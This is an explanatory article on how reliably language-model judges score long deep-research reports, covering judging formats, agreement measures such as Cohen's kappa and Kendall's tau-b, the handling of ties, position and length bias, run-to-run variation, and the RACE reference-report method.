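# How reliably language models judge long research reports

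## How a language model grades a research report

A deep research system is an AI system that answers a question by searching for material, reading it and writing a report with citations. These reports run to thousands of words and have no single correct version, so developers and researchers often use another language model, called a *judge*, to score, compare or rank them. In *meta-evaluation*, researchers test how far they can trust the judge, usually by comparing its verdicts with those of experts or by checking whether it catches planted errors.

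### What the judge has to read

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes deep research systems as working in a loop. The system splits the question into smaller ones, fetches material from search engines and other tools, keeps and prunes its notes, and writes an answer that cites its sources. It can change its plan after reading what it found, whereas plain retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique, follows fixed steps to look up passages and add them to the model's prompt.

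Research reports are long, and their length varies widely. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 200 Chinese reports, among other texts. These reports ranged from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 158,000, with a median of about 9,600. The answers in MT-Bench, an earlier test of judges, average 194 tokens.

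Besides handling a report's length, a judge has to assess its coverage, consistency, depth and support from sources. For example, a report on whether a town should replace its thirty diesel buses with battery buses should cover winter range, charging and the depot's grid connection. It should not say that a bus lasts twelve years in the cost chapter and fifteen in the summary. It should explain why the costs differ as well as list prices, and its sources should support its claims. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) divides support from sources into citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they stand beside, and citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support. To assess either, a judge needs the text of the sources as well as the report.

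Experts can check all this, but it takes them a long time. The five experts Hwang and colleagues hired took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on one question, and 90 minutes when they also had to assess relevance, coverage and citations separately. They were paid an average of $31 an hour. In the main experiment, two experts made each of 200 such three-way comparisons, which at that pace would take 300 to 333 hours and cost around $10,000. For a medical data set that Chen and colleagues reused, eight graduate students assessed reports based on thirty clinical papers. They were paid about RMB 100 an hour and about RMB 58,000 in total, which implies some 580 hours of work.

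Cheaper grading exists, but it covers less. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for verdicts on 640 of their own reports, which had a median length of about 9,600 tokens. At least two readers judged each report, so each reading cost less than $1.80. The readers scored structure, presentation and bias, but were not asked to check every fact.

The number of comparisons also grows fast. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected reports from nine systems on forty questions, which makes 1,440 possible pairs. People judged 80 of these pairs, while language models judged all of them, which still took a recorded 688 million tokens.

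Some of these verdicts go into leaderboards. Wu and colleagues put OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research first with 83.08 points out of 100, and LongCat second with 82.62. LongCat comes from Meituan, where several of the study's authors work. Developers also use judges to choose among drafts. In this method, called best-of-N selection, a system writes several reports and keeps the one the judge ranks first. Developers also train models by rewarding them for reports that the judge scores highly or prefers. The judge's errors affect these uses differently. A leaderboard averages many verdicts, so random errors partly cancel out, while a choice between two drafts depends on one verdict. Training pushes a system towards whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

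### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Here are two invented reports on the council's question, in summary.

- Report A: replace all thirty buses in 2028. A table compares purchase, energy and repair costs and arrives at a saving of €4 million. There is nothing on winter range.
- Report B: replace ten buses first. There are two case studies from towns with cold winters and a section on the depot's grid connection, but no total cost.

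The table below gives a minimal prompt for each judging format and an output that a judge might produce. The question and the full text of the reports would come before each instruction. Listwise ranking differs from pairwise comparison only when there are three or more texts, so its example adds a report C, which just lists bus models.

| Format | Instruction | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring (one report at a time) | Rate how well this report answers the question, from 0 to 100. Give a reason. | Report A: "Clear cost comparison, winter range missing. 85." Report B, in a separate run: "Strong on risks, no total cost. 85." |
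| Pairwise comparison | Which report answers the question better? Reply A, B or tie. Give a reason. | "B. The council could act on report A and lose service in January." |
| Listwise ranking | Rank these reports from best to worst. | "B, A, C" |

Prompts used in practice are longer, and many include a *rubric*, a list of criteria that is often specific to the question. In the pointwise prompt of Wu and colleagues, the judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5 using a written description of each level, then gives a reason and the passages it relied on. In their pairwise prompt, the judge picks a winner or a tie on each criterion and rates the strength of the preference as 0 for a tie, 1 for a slight advantage, or 2 for a substantial one. They run every pair in both orders because of position bias, a tendency to prefer a text for its place in the prompt.

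Designers also have to decide how to handle ties. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-option mode that forces a choice, a three-option mode that adds a tie, and a four-option mode that splits ties into "both good" and "both bad".

Researchers can convert one format into another. Scores of 85 and 80 imply a preference for the first report, and a ranking of three reports contains three pairwise preferences. A weakness of pointwise scoring is that tied scores don't show which report the judge prefers. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' scores bunched together, most often at 80 and 85, so that reports of clearly different quality received the same score. The judge that gave two reports 85 in the table may well still prefer one of them.

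### Alignment error

An *alignment error* is a verdict that departs from the expert judgement or criteria the judge is meant to stand in for. The term does not appear to be standard in the literature on judges, where "alignment" usually means agreement with people, measured in various ways. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists correlation with human ratings, correlation between rankings of systems, agreement with pairwise preferences and agreement with pooled human labels. *Judging the Judges* (2024) relies on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts a judgement as poorly aligned when it differs from the human score by more than a tenth of the scale. By that rule, a score of 85 out of 100 is poorly aligned if the experts gave 74, even if the judge ranks every report correctly. *Understanding DeepResearch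 via Reports* (2025) uses "alignment" for the process of rewriting the judge's prompt until its scores on 120 reports came close to the average of three experts' scores.

*When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of classical texts and their translations, uses "alignment" in a different sense, to mean matching the corresponding passages of two texts. A wrong match is only one possible cause of an alignment error in the sense used here.

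If a judge picks report A when experts prefer report B, it may have applied different criteria from the experts. For example, it may have rewarded a tidy cost table when the experts wanted to know whether the advice would still work in a cold January. Liu and colleagues examined 52 cases that at least two of three widely used models got wrong, and attributed 63.5% of them to criteria that differed from the rubric.

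The judge may also have failed to match corresponding passages. If report B covers repair costs in a chapter on staffing, a judge that compares only the two reports' cost chapters will conclude that B left them out. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues first have a model select the passages in both reports that address the same issue and explain why they belong together. Their final prompt then warns that a passage missing from the selection may still be in the report. The evidence for this cause is thinner, because the safeguard suggests that its designers expected the fault but doesn't show how often it decides a verdict.

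The remaining possibility is that the judge missed a fault of fact or reasoning. For example, the €4 million saving may come from comparing twelve years of diesel costs with ten years of battery-bus costs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted single errors like this in reports and in records of the research process, then tested whether judges scored the original higher. Even the best judges scored the original higher in fewer than 55% of cases overall.

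A wrong verdict can have more than one of these causes, and readers can't tell which from the verdict alone. They have to read the judge's reasons or put a known fault in the report before the judge grades it.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an expert and a judge each compare ten pairs of reports.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | tie | tie |
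| Judge | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | A | A | tie |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of pairs with the same verdict, here seven in ten, or 70%. Some of that would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the expert and the judge each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. The expert used A, B and tie in proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge in proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. So $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.41$, and kappa is $(0.70 - 0.41)/(1 - 0.41)$, or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

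*Kendall's tau-b* compares two orderings, and suits scores and rankings. Take four reports on one question:

| Report | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score (0–10) | 9 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge's score (0–100) | 80 | 85 | 80 | 70 |

Four reports make six pairs. Expert and judge put three of them in the same order (W–Z, X–Y and X–Z) and one in opposite orders (W–X). The judge alone ties W with Y, and the expert alone ties Y with Z. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ in opposite orders, and $T_j$ and $T_e$ tied only by the judge and only by the expert,

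$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_j)(C + D + T_e)}} = \frac{3 - 1}{\sqrt{5 \times 5}} = 0.4$$

Tau-b runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated orderings average zero. Researchers compute it on single reports, as here, to get *instance-level* agreement. For *system-level* agreement, they average each system's scores over many questions and then compare the two rankings of systems. The two levels of agreement can differ a good deal.

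### Ties and the chance level

If the experts always name a winner, a judge that flips a coin to choose between reports A and B will match them 50% of the time, which is the figure readers tend to expect from chance. If the experts call a tie in one pair out of five, the same judge will match them only 40% of the time. If the judge and the experts each choose A, B or a tie at random and equally often, they will agree 33% of the time.

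Published results can be analyzed in the same way. Wu and colleagues report 86.25% agreement with human verdicts and a kappa of 0.746 on 80 pairs, seven of which were ties according to the human verdict. Solving the formula for $p_e$ gives a chance level of about 46%. Chen and colleagues give credit for a tie only when the judge's verdict and the reference verdict are both ties, and they compare their results with a "random pairwise baseline" of 0.5. That baseline is right for their creative-writing pairs, which have no ties, but where the reference verdicts include ties, a coin flip would score slightly below 0.5 because it never picks a tie.

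Dropping the ties changes the result again. In eight of the ten pairs above, neither verdict is a tie, and the verdicts match on six of those eight. Agreement rises from 70% to 75%, but kappa falls from 0.49 to 0.47 because chance agreement is higher with only two labels. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support systems, the same two judge models agreed on 66% of comparisons when ties were counted and 82% when they were dropped.

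Half credit counts a pair as half an agreement when only one side calls a tie. Hwang and colleagues write that it would raise agreement between their experts from 55.0% to 82.9%, but it could not raise it that far. The experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit could add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The 82.9% must come from some other rule, perhaps full credit.

Ties matter most for pointwise scores, because the usual rule counts a tie as a failure to pick the better report. In *Time to REFLECT*, one judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.0% on 140 pairs with planted reasoning errors, where picking at random would have scored about 50%. The model probably gave nearly every pair equal scores, which would mean it missed the errors rather than preferred the flawed reports. If so, the 55% ceiling in that study is also further from chance than it looks.

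The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' finding that one Qwen3 model's pointwise accuracy fell from 52.5% on pairs to 22.8% on rankings of four reports. If 30% of the pairs had tied and been counted as errors, the model would have been right on three quarters of the rest. Four reports can be ordered in 24 ways, so the chance level for a full ranking is about 4%. Most of the drop comes from the harder task, and a fair comparison would measure each score against its own chance level.

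## Order, length and repeated runs in tests on short answers

A pairwise verdict can change when the two texts switch order, when one gets longer without getting better, or when the judge runs again on the same prompt. Researchers have mostly measured these effects on chatbot answers, which are short and inexpensive to test in bulk. Chen and colleagues have also swapped the order of long documents, and Wu and colleagues have done the same with research reports.

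### Order swaps on MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. To test for position bias, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 each opening question twice, producing 80 pairs of similar answers. Three models then judged every pair in both orders. A judge counted as consistent if it reached the same verdict about the two answers each time.

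| Judge | Consistent | Leaned to the first answer | Leaned to the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

These models are long out of date, and the test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. But GPT-4 favored the first answer six times as often as the second, whereas random errors would have favored each about equally.

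The prompt already included an instruction to avoid position bias. With a shorter prompt that omitted both this instruction and the request for an explanation, GPT-4's consistency fell only to 62.5%, or two fewer consistent pairs out of 80.

Consistency depended much more on which answers were compared. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a model of similar strength, and on 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on math and on coding to 36% on the humanities. Research reports probably have more in common with the humanities questions than with math or coding.

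The study's best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Those figures leave out ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict that flipped with the order as a tie. With ties included, agreement was 66% and 63%. Leaving out the flipped verdicts makes unstable judges in particular look more reliable than they are. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous models, Claude agreed with people on 84% of votes without ties and GPT-4 on 87%, but those figures cover only 1,475 votes for Claude and 1,944 for GPT-4, out of roughly 3,060 each.

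### Fifteen judges and the gap in quality

*Judging the Judges*, a 2025 paper by Lin Shi, Chiyu Ma and colleagues, extends the test to 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts. (The 2024 study that relies on Scott's pi is a different paper with the same main title.) The answers come from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a software-development benchmark. The paper uses three measures:

- *Repetition stability* is the share of runs in which the judge gives its most common verdict on a prompt, averaged over prompts.
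- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.
- *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the lean. It runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for one that always picks the second.

The formula for preference fairness looks complicated, but it simplifies. If the judge sticks with the first position in $p$ pairs and with the second in $r$ pairs, the raw score is

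$$r \cdot \frac{r}{r+p} - p \cdot \frac{p}{r+p} = r - p$$

The paper then rescales this to the range from −1 to 1. A judge that sticks with the first position in 15 pairs out of 100 and with the second in 5 scores −0.10.

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
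| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o almost always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated, but its choice changed with the order of the answers in about a quarter of MT-Bench pairs. Random variation can't explain those changes. The other stability figures look slightly better than they are, because each prompt ran only three times. With two possible verdicts, at least two of the three runs must agree, so the lowest possible score is two thirds. A score of 0.96 therefore means that one run differed from the other two on about one prompt in eight.

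The direction of a judge's lean can also change between benchmarks. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but clearly favored the second answer on DevBench. The DevBench prompt allowed ties and the MT-Bench prompt did not, so the change may not be due to subject matter alone.

*Judging the Judges* also reports that judges are more consistent when the two answers differ more in quality. This is plausible, but part of the result follows from how the paper measures the gap in quality. It takes the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, and counts each contradictory pair as half a win. If a judge is consistent on only 40% of pairs, the other 60% add 30 points to the win rate, which must then fall between 30% and 70%, so low consistency rules out a wide gap.

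Sage, a test suite from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem because its designers set the gap between answers by choosing which models wrote them. Each of 650 questions has six answers, and the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different strength. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini-2.5-Flash.

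| Judge | Inconsistent, easy set | Inconsistent, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

This is much better evidence that close pairs are the unstable ones. The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions, with a different student judging each order. They therefore include disagreement between students, which makes the test stricter for the students than for the models.

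Feng and colleagues also tested three small models on 1,120 pairs. Llama3-8B contradicted itself in 76.2% of them, Qwen-3-4B in 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite in 25.3%. These figures include pairs in which the judge picked the same position after the swap, which is order-swap inconsistency in the strict sense, and pairs in which it changed its verdict from a win to a tie.

Llama3-8B's inconsistency rate is too high to come from randomness alone, so the model must have favored one position. A judge that ignored position would contradict itself most often if it guessed evenly among the first answer, the second and a tie, and it would then do so in two thirds of pairs. For the other two models, the swap doesn't show how much of the inconsistency comes from order and how much from chance.

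### Running the same judge again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured chance variation more directly by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that question. The median rate across questions was lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of questions had a rate above 20%.

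The chance that two runs disagree is about 18%, calculated from the question-by-question results in Yagubyan's paper. Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run, but this leaves out cases where the first run gives the minority verdict and the second returns to the majority. The experiment also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the variation may be position bias.

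Those runs used a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its output, and at temperature 0 the share of dissenting verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which Gemini-2.5-Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each at temperature 0 with identical input. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time, so the average disagreement across all 50 pairs was 6.4%. The same system came out ahead overall in all ten runs.

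Voting over repeated runs reduces this noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a vote over 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable questions, a vote needed 15 runs to reach 90% agreement, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect than rerunning it. Two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases.

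A vote over repeated runs only recovers the judge's usual answer, which may be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature 0, including models released as late as March 2026. They measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins, over both orders, was from 50%. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, and both it and Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability above 0.95.

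This measure understates instability, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If ties are ignored, it is half the size of preference fairness, so a value of 0.192 implies that at least 38% of pairs flipped. GPT-5.4's value of 0.083 implies at least 17%.

### A model of position bias

A simple model shows how the gap in quality and the order combine. Suppose the judge rates text A above text B by a margin $d$, and the first position is worth an extra $b$. The logistic function $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the total into a probability:

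$$P(\text{picks A} \mid \text{A first}) = s(d+b), \qquad P(\text{picks A} \mid \text{A second}) = s(d-b)$$

With $d = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, the judge picks A with probability $s(1.4) = 0.80$ when A comes first and $s(-0.6) = 0.35$ when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, they contradict each other with probability

$$0.80 \times 0.65 + 0.20 \times 0.35 = 0.59$$

The first product (0.52) is the chance that the judge picks the first position both times, and the second (0.07) is the chance that it picks the second position both times. The next table repeats the calculation for other margins.

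| Margin $d$ | Contradictions, $b = 0$ | Contradictions, $b = 1$ | Share of agreeing verdicts that pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 59% | 69% |
| 1 | 39% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 21% | 29% | 98% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% | over 99% |

Close pairs produce the most contradictions, as in Sage. The column for $b = 0$ shows that many contradictions would occur even without position bias, because the judge in this model is very random. Judges as stable as GPT-4o are far less random. A judge with no randomness would contradict itself whenever $d$ is smaller than $b$ and never when it is larger. With $b = 1$, it would contradict itself every time at $d = 0.4$ and never at $d = 2$.

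*BayesJudge* (2026) estimates an offset of this kind for three judges, using swapped pairs from SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries. The estimates are −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, where a negative value means the judge favors the second text. If the last figure is read as $b$, that judge would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 91% of the time. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench, so an offset measured on one task is a poor guide to the offset on another.

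### What running both orders repairs

Zheng and colleagues recommend running each pair in both orders and declaring a winner only if the verdicts agree. In the logistic model this removes the offset completely from the verdicts that remain. The odds that both verdicts pick A, as against both picking B, are

$$\frac{P(\text{A twice})}{P(\text{B twice})} = e^{d+b} \times e^{d-b} = e^{2d}$$

and $b$ has dropped out. The price is the number of pairs left undecided. In the example with $d = 0.4$, 59% of pairs become ties, and 31% of the remaining verdicts still go to the text that the judge rates lower on average.

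For a leaderboard, random order takes fewer runs than judging every pair in both orders. Averaged over the two positions, text A wins 58% of the time, against 60% for a judge with no offset, so the bias nearly cancels out. This works only if each system appears equally often in each position. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that in the MT-Bench data, Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while LLaMA-13B appeared first far more often than second. Collecting more verdicts with the same imbalance would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

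A judge can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues put three example verdicts in the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

### Length and self-preference

Swapping the order does not remove a bias that depends on the text rather than its position. If the judge favors length, the longer text gets a higher score in either position, and that advantage is part of $d$.

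To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the items in 23 answers that contained a numbered list, without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical. *OffsetBias* (2024) found that, for one judge model, length began to matter once the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

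Newer results conflict. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict across their 21 judges on MT-Bench. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* fits a statistical model to MT-Bench data and gets a positive length effect of 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. The two figures are on different scales and may come from different judges. The near-zero correlation is a little surprising, because longer answers often contain more useful material, so even a fair judge might prefer them somewhat. Neither figure shows how judges treat deliberate padding. Whether length affects verdicts on research reports is still an open question. Twofold differences in length are probably common among such reports, since those in Chen and colleagues' collection varied widely.

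The evidence on self-preference, a judge's tendency to prefer its own answers, is weaker. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that judges and people gave to six models. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also preferred some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not prefer itself. They drew no conclusion, because a proper test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

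In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 of 29 questions. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for the first position, but acknowledges that it could be self-preference, because "Response A" is also the paper's name for the answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

### What is known of the causes

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the way these models read text from left to right, but they did not test either idea. In their tests, Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75.0% of pairs. When they renamed the two assistants in the prompt, it favored the first in only 11.2% and the second in 28.7%. Much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". If a prompt always calls the first report "A", a preference for that label can't be distinguished from a preference for the first position.

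Later studies mostly report what position bias varies with. *Judging the Judges* finds that the model family, the task and the systems being compared all predict consistency, while prompt length hardly matters. The result on length comes from short answers, and it would be risky to extend it to texts fifty times as long. Norman and colleagues found less position bias in large and reasoning models than in small, cheap ones, but there were clear exceptions. They had predicted a bias below 0.05 for three reasoning models, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro met that prediction.

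Feng and colleagues propose that judges are inconsistent because they change their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had each judge write a rubric once per question and apply it to all 15 pairs, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. A fixed rubric should have helped more if shifting criteria were the main cause.

### Reasoning first, or averaging the output

Having a judge write out its reasoning before the verdict helps in some formats and not in others. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four models with and without a short explanation first. When the judge had to name the better of two answers, the explanation helped the smaller models a good deal. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was right on 68.9% of RewardBench pairs with it and 58.9% without. GPT-4o did slightly better there without it. When the judge gave scores,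 leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was built to reason at length. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, a newer model with adjustable reasoning, gave more consistent verdicts when it reasoned more. Debate between several copies of a model improved consistency less reliably. On the hard set, it raised one small Qwen model's inconsistency from 38.6% to 65.1% but lowered a larger one's from 64.9% to 51.8%.

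Averaging the judge's output distribution has better support. Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual practice is to keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives two reports a 60% chance of an 8, with the other 40% on a 9 for the first report and on a 7 for the second. Both get an 8, but their averages are 8.4 and 7.6. Wang and colleagues found that the average was more accurate than the most likely score or verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. With GPT-4o, the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the average picked the right answer in 72% of those. Averaging might also break some of the ties at 80 and 85 that Liu and colleagues found.

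Averaging the two probabilities can also settle pairs with contradictory verdicts. In the example with $d = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, the two printed verdicts contradict each other 59% of the time, but the probabilities, 0.80 and 0.35, average 0.58, which always favors text A. In the logistic model, averaging always recovers the judge's own preference, however large the offset, but it can't correct a preference that experts don't share.

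Averaging over a model's possible verdicts requires access to its probabilities, and it makes less difference when the model reasons first, because the probabilities then concentrate more on one verdict. On RewardBench pairs, the average spread of GPT-4o's verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one.

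## Scoring against a reference report or a checklist

A judge that scores research reports one at a time tends to give them uniformly high scores, as Du, Xu and colleagues found in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). Some benchmark designers therefore have the judge score each report against a *reference report* on the same question. Others break the score into many small yes-or-no questions for the judge to answer.

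### How RACE scores a report

The best-known method with a reference report is RACE, which Du and colleagues developed for DeepResearch Bench. The benchmark has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. RACE scores a report in five steps:

1. A model removes the citations and the list of sources, because long citation formats can disturb the judge.
2. The judge reads the task and sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights.
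3. The judge writes criteria for each dimension that suit the task, and gives each criterion a weight.
4. The judge reads the target report and the reference report together. For every criterion it writes a short comparison, then scores both reports from 0 to 10.
5. The weighted scores add up to one total for each report, and the final score is the target's share of the two totals:

$$\text{final score} = \frac{\text{target}}{\text{target} + \text{reference}}$$

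The judge compares two reports, as in pairwise comparison, but its output is a score for each instead of a winner.

The weights in this calculation come from an example in Du and colleagues' prompt, for a task on investing in suburban charging stations. The scores are invented.

| Report | Comprehensiveness (0.30) | Insight (0.35) | Instruction-following (0.20) | Readability (0.15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
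| Reference | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Target P | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Target Q | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.5 |

Target P gets 7/14, or 0.50, and target Q gets 8.5/15.5, or 0.548. Leaderboards multiply these scores by 100, so a report that the judge rates much better leads by 4.8 points.

The judge never sees the citations, so RACE can't reward good sourcing. A separate procedure called FACT checks whether the cited pages support the claims. In the published results, Google's Gemini Deep Research had the highest RACE score, but only 81% of its citations supported the claims they were attached to, compared with 90% for Perplexity Deep Research.

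### What the division does to the scores

The final score depends as much on the reference's total as on the target's.

| Target's total | Reference at 5 | Reference at 7 | Reference at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0 | 41.7 | 35.7 |
| 7 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 43.8 |
| 8.5 | 63.0 | 54.8 | 48.6 |
| 10 | 66.7 | 58.8 | 52.6 |

A report scores 50 if the judge rates it equal to the reference. If the reference is rated 7 out of 10, even a perfect report scores only 58.8. A score of 45 means that the judge gave the target 45/55 of the reference's total, or 18% less. Du and colleagues suggest reading scores of 45 and 50 much like human scores of 90 and 100, which understates the gap as 10%.

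The compression doesn't change which of two reports on the same question scores higher, and it shrinks the judge's random errors along with the real differences. It mostly misleads people who take the size of the gaps literally, but it also matters to anyone who sets a cutoff. Liu and colleagues, who use RACE scores as labels, had to choose a much smaller maximum gap for them than for another benchmark's scores.

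The choice of reference is a bigger problem. Du and colleagues used reports that Gemini Deep Research produced in April 2025 as references, and that system then scored highest of those tested, at 48.88. A system compared with its own recent reports should score close to 50 whatever their quality. OpenAI's system fell below the reference at 46.98, which is more informative because it was compared with another system's reports. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also from the same family as the system that wrote the references. Three judges from OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with human experts almost as often, which makes it less likely that Gemini strongly favored its own family but doesn't rule it out.

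A reference can also affect what the judge notices. If the reference on the town's buses leaves out winter range, a target that leaves it out too may look complete. The criteria offer some protection, because the judge writes them from the task alone. A reference also represents only one reading of the question. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the tasks in DeepResearch Bench for often omitting the intended audience, format or scope. A report may lose points if its choice on any of these is reasonable but differs from the reference.

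The references can change a close ranking even when the judge's scores for the systems stay the same. Suppose system X gets 8 on one question and 6 on another, while system Y gets 6 and 8, so their averages are equal. If the references get 4 and 8, X ends up with 54.8 and Y with 55.0. If the references get 8 and 4, the order reverses. The gap is only 0.2 points, but three systems in the original results scored between 40.18 and 40.24.

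Reference reports also become less useful as research systems improve. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a RACE score of 53.08 for its DualGraph system with GPT-5, and Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 58.03 for their DuMate system. Because the judge can give a report at most 10, an average of 58 is possible only if it gives the references no more than about 7.2. That leaves little room for higher scores unless the judge starts to mark the references down. RACE is still used, however. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) includes it and describes the official leaderboard's results as specific to the evaluator, so scores from different judges should not be compared.

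### The human study behind RACE

To validate RACE, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees in relevant fields. For each of the 50 Chinese tasks, three of them scored reports from four systems, which gave six pairs of reports per task and 300 in all. The judge's preference matched the human one in 71.33% of pairs, while the annotators matched each other in 68.44%. Du and colleagues did not run this test on the English half of the benchmark.

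The comparison looks like a win for the judge, but it depends on what "the human one" means. According to the paper's appendix, it is the preference implied by the three experts' average score. An average is less noisy than a single expert, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose each expert picks the better report with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

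$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which comes to 68.4% when $q$ is about 0.80. A majority of three such experts would be right about 90% of the time, and a fourth expert would match that majority in about 74% of pairs. By this rough calculation, the judge would be slightly worse than one more expert.

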